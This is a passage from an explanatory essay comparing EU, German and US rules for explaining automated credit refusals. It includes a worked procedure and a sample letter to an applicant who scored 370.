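The Federal Court of Justice found "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* too vague for a court order, and held that the GDPR gives people no right to learn how scientifically sound a score is. The new law now requires that kind of information in almost the same words, so judges will have to decide what those words mean. Lenders can help by being more specific than the law. An applicant would learn far more from "Of every 100 past borrowers with a score near 370, 20 defaulted within a year" than from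 "high risk", provided the lender has the records to support the figure.

The law also prohibits basing scores on someone's age, sex or name, sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or address data. A model like Nubank's, which works from raw transactions, would have difficulty complying with the ban on payment data. The lender in the worked example uses how long an applicant has lived at an address. It is debatable whether this counts as "address data", so a cautious German lender would drop it, which would also remove the 40-point deduction.

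Where a credit bureau scores people's ability and willingness to pay, the law limits which unpaid debts can count. An ordinary unpaid bill counts only if the debtor has not disputed it and the creditor has sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and has warned that a bureau might take the debt into account. Debts that a court has confirmed or the debtor has expressly acknowledged count without these steps. Because a particular debt might not qualify, an explanation that mentions only "arrears" does not give an applicant enough information to check whether it should have counted.

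As worded, the duty to disclose doesn't depend on a refusal, which would answer much of Hubrig's complaint. But the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities, holds that the provision applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22. If such a decision exists only after a score has hurt someone, people who are just curious may have no right to the weights under either law.

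According to the same resolution, the exceptions for contracts and consent remain available, so a lender may be able to avoid using section 37a. The authorities still expect organisations to consider the section's lists when they justify using personal data on other grounds. A lender that relies on the contract exception so it can keep using addresses should be ready to explain why it needs them.

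### The American notice

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones for the refusal. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards.

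The official commentary on Regulation B says that if a lender used a scoring system, the reasons it gives must come from factors the system actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, they can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had lived there for too short a time.

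An American notice might give the applicant who scored 370 three accurate reasons: delinquent credit obligations, length of residence and insufficient income. The applicant would not learn that clearing the arrears was insufficient, that the address and the arrears interacted, or how far the score was from 500. The lender would also have no general duty under these rules to have a person reconsider the case.

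The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific reasons, just as other lenders must. The Bureau also warned lenders against picking the closest item on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. Circulars are only guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw them without changing the regulation. Lenders would still have to give specific, principal reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it.

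| | GDPR, as the courts read it | US credit rules |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | An automated decision seriously affects someone | A lender refuses credit, by whatever method |
| Who has to act first | Usually the applicant, by asking | The lender |
| Content | Data used, how the system used them, and why this result | Specific principal reasons |
| Effect of changed data | One accepted way of explaining | Not required |
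| Human review | Required when the lender relies on a contract or consent | Not required |

Few people know that they can make a request under Article 15, so that right will mostly help the well informed. The American notice reaches everyone but gives them less information. The lender described earlier approves good scores automatically and has officers decide the rest without seeing the score. The officers' refusals would require reasons in the United States but might fall outside Article 22.

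### Two newer European rights

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive narrows this difference. It applies from 20 November 2026, and Germany enacted its scoring law in the statute that implements it. A creditor that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay and, where relevant, disclose that it assessed them by automated processing. It must also tell them that they can have a person assess the case and how to contest the decision. Applicants can request a clear explanation, give their own view and ask for a review whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data. These rights apply when an officer decides with a score on the screen, and perhaps when a model only sorts the applications an officer receives.

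Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a significant adverse decision about them. The organisation must explain what part the system played in the decision and the decision's main elements. The systems covered include ones that assess creditworthiness and others used in hiring, education and public benefits. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so for most refused loans it will add little to the directive and the GDPR. It should matter more to someone who has lost a job or a university place after a person made the final decision.

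The AI Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as credit models, to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but depends on their definition of "high-risk", so lenders can't assume that postponing the rules would also postpone Article 86.

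In the same month the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new wording would describe when organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them, and would make the exception for contracts easier to use. A year later, on 26 November 2026, the Datenschutzkonferenz still treated Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The proposal would have left the right to an explanation in place, but a lender should keep its legal ground for automated decisions under review.

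### Answering a request

If the applicant who scored 370 writes to the lender to ask why, the lender normally has one month to reply under the GDPR. With the right records, an analyst can prepare the reply in an hour or two.

1. Retrieve the application exactly as the model received it, together with the version of the model, the cut-off and the score. Data from today's customer file won't do, because the applicant may have paid off the arrears since.
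2. Run the saved model on the saved application. It should return 370. If it returns 380, someone has to find out why before anyone writes to the applicant, since an explanation of the wrong calculation is worthless.
3. Calculate the ranking of factors, using the reference case that the lender chose in advance, and find two or three sets of changes that would have led to approval.
4. Check the results. The shares must add up to the whole gap between the two scores. Each set of changes, put through the model, must reach 500. The analyst should also change the top-ranked factor alone and see whether the decision changes, because that is what the applicant is likely to try.
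5. Write the explanation in plain words, and ask a colleague from another department what they would do if they received it. If the colleague says "pay off the arrears and apply again", the letter needs another draft.
6. Invite the applicant to correct the data. If the arrears turn out to belong to someone else, correct the entry, run the application again and tell whoever supplied the data. The new score of 470 is still a refusal, so the applicant needs a new explanation as well.
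7. Offer a review by someone with the authority to approve the loan. The reviewer should see the application and whatever the applicant has sent, and should have time to read them.
8. Save the letter with the records it came from.

If the lender bought its score from a bureau, it can carry out only some of these steps. Its contract should require the bureau to supply an explanation within a fixed time, say ten days, since involving a second company does not extend the applicant's month. If either company believes part of the explanation is a trade secret, it has to take that part to the regulator or a court and send the applicant the rest.

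The second step, reproducing the score, often causes the most trouble. A lender may have saved the model but not the program that prepares its data. If one version of that program replaces a missing entry with zero and another uses the average, the same model can produce different scores. Lenders can detect this problem with little effort by trying to reproduce the scores for 50 randomly chosen old refusals each month.

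### A letter to the applicant who scored 370

The letter below is for an EU lender that relies on the contract exception and uses its own model. The lender must send some of this information with the refusal and the rest only if the applicant asks, but sending everything at once is simpler.

| Text of the letter | Duty it meets |
|---|---|
| We have refused your application for a loan. | Consumer Credit Directive: tell the applicant of the refusal without delay |
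| A computer model made this decision. It gave you a score of 370, and we require 500. | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), and the directive: disclose the automated decision |
| The model used three facts about you: your income (€40,000), one account in arrears, and the time at your current address (one year). | GDPR, Article 15: give access to the data, and show which data the model used |
| The arrears are with [creditor], and we learned of them from [credit bureau]. | GDPR, Article 15(1)(g): name the source of the data |
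| We compared you with someone who earns €50,000, has no arrears and has lived at one address for five years. The arrears lowered your score most (80 points), followed by your recent move (60) and your income (40). | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): explain the procedure actually applied; the Wiesbaden court also required a ranking |
| These figures include 40 points that we deduct when someone has arrears and has also moved within the last two years. We have divided them equally. | The same duty: without this sentence the ranking would hide a rule that affected the result |
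| Clearing the arrears would have raised your score to 470, which is not enough. We would have approved you with no arrears and either an income of €47,500 or four years at your address. | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), in the form suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
| We may change our model, so we cannot promise that the same figures will apply next time. | No specific duty, but it keeps the previous statement from misleading |
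| If any of these facts is wrong, tell us. We will correct it and assess your application again. | GDPR, Article 16: correct inaccurate data. The new assessment also serves the right to contest |
| You can ask [name, telephone number] to have a person review the decision. You can send anything you would like us to consider. | GDPR, Article 22(3), and the directive: human review, a chance to give one's own view, and a way to contest |
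| You can also complain to [data protection authority]. | GDPR, Article 15(1)(f): mention the right to complain |

The letter is about 250 words long and contains no formula. It still discloses quite a lot about the model, and some lenders will object to the sentence about the 40 points. They could leave out the number and say only that the two factors together counted for more than each would separately. But they should mention the interaction, because the applicant can't understand the result without it.

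A German lender relying on section 37a would have to add a sentence explaining how informative a score of 370 is, and list anyone else who had received the score. A US lender could use the ranking for its list of principal reasons. It would also have to include the standard notice about unlawful discrimination. Because information from a credit bureau contributed to the refusal, it would have to add the bureau's contact details and the other disclosures that US credit reporting law requires.

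A lender could not list all the inputs to a 300-input model in a letter. It would have to group them, for example into payment history, existing debt and income, give the most influential ones in detail, and provide the full list on request. Grouping can hide a strange rule, such as one about recent changes of address, in an ordinary-sounding category, so an auditor should occasionally compare a sample of letters with what the model did.

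### Patterns that no letter shows

A lender can send every refused applicant an honest letter and still treat a whole group badly. Suppose its model refuses 15 per cent of seasonal workers who would have repaid, but only 6 per cent of other people who would have repaid. Each refused worker learns, accurately, that irregular income counted against them. The letters don't include either percentage, and an applicant can't work them out from a single case. Similarly, a letter explaining that the health algorithm predicted low costs would not have helped a patient it had ranked too low.

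In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll prefers policy that reveals the assumptions, choices and tests behind a system to policy that seeks an explanation of each thing it does. This is the better way to discover unfairness between groups, because someone has to compare outcomes across many people, and normally only the lender or a supervisor has the records. A consumer organisation could collect a few hundred letters and notice that they mention recent moves surprisingly often. But it would hear only from people who had been turned down, so it couldn't calculate what share of all movers the lender refuses.

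The letters are still useful because statistics for a whole group can't be used to correct a mistake in one applicant's file. A lender that relied on only the letters or only the statistics would leave some errors uncorrected, and the cost of doing both is modest.

### Depending on experts

People who receive an explanation mostly have to take it on trust. Zeynep Pamuk's *Politics and Expertise* (2021) examines what happens to democracy when citizens depend on experts whose claims they can't easily judge. Credit scoring has the same problem on a small scale. The phone customer in Vienna had to go to court over a €10 contract, and the court needed an expert to say what would count as a sufficient explanation.

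Regulators don't always catch inadequate explanations. The Hessian data protection authority accepted SCHUFA's general explanations in 2020, but five years later the court in Wiesbaden found them inadequate. In the meantime, an applicant who trusted the authority would have believed there was nothing more to ask for.

A model that people can calculate for themselves makes this dependence much smaller. With SCHUFA's 12 criteria and published points, people can add up their own score and check it against the one they were given. They still can't tell whether the criteria predict default, or whether a different set would be fairer, without data on millions of other people. Pamuk has proposed a form of science court, in which ordinary citizens hear experts question one another about a policy question and then reach a judgment. That would be far too elaborate for a single refusal, but it might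 suit questions such as whether credit bureaus should be allowed to count people's addresses at all. Statisticians can tell a citizens' panel how much accuracy the addresses add, but they have no special authority on whether the gain is worth it.

### Making the refusal the applicant's fault

Advice about what to change can also suggest that the applicant caused the refusal. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations can give people a false impression of control over a system, so that others hold them responsible for its decisions. They worry that designers could exploit this to avoid blame.

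The objection applies to the letter above, which tells the applicant that an income of €47,500 would have helped, as if anyone could earn another €7,500 just by trying harder. But the lender set the cut-off at 500 and built the model that takes points off for a recent move. An applicant who had to move because of a flood may reasonably feel insulted to read that four years at one address would have been enough.

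Careful wording helps a little. The letter uses "we require" and "we deduct" to present the rules as the lender's own, and it includes a question about mistakes in the data and an offer of a review. A lender could also put the question and the offer before the advice. It should leave out changes that nobody can make on purpose, and never present a counterfactual as a recommendation.

The lender could offer a more substantial remedy by promising to approve the applicant if, within six months, the arrears are gone, the income has reached €47,500 and nothing else has got worse. The lender would then bear the risk of changes to its model during those six months, and an applicant who had done what the letter described would not be refused again for new reasons.
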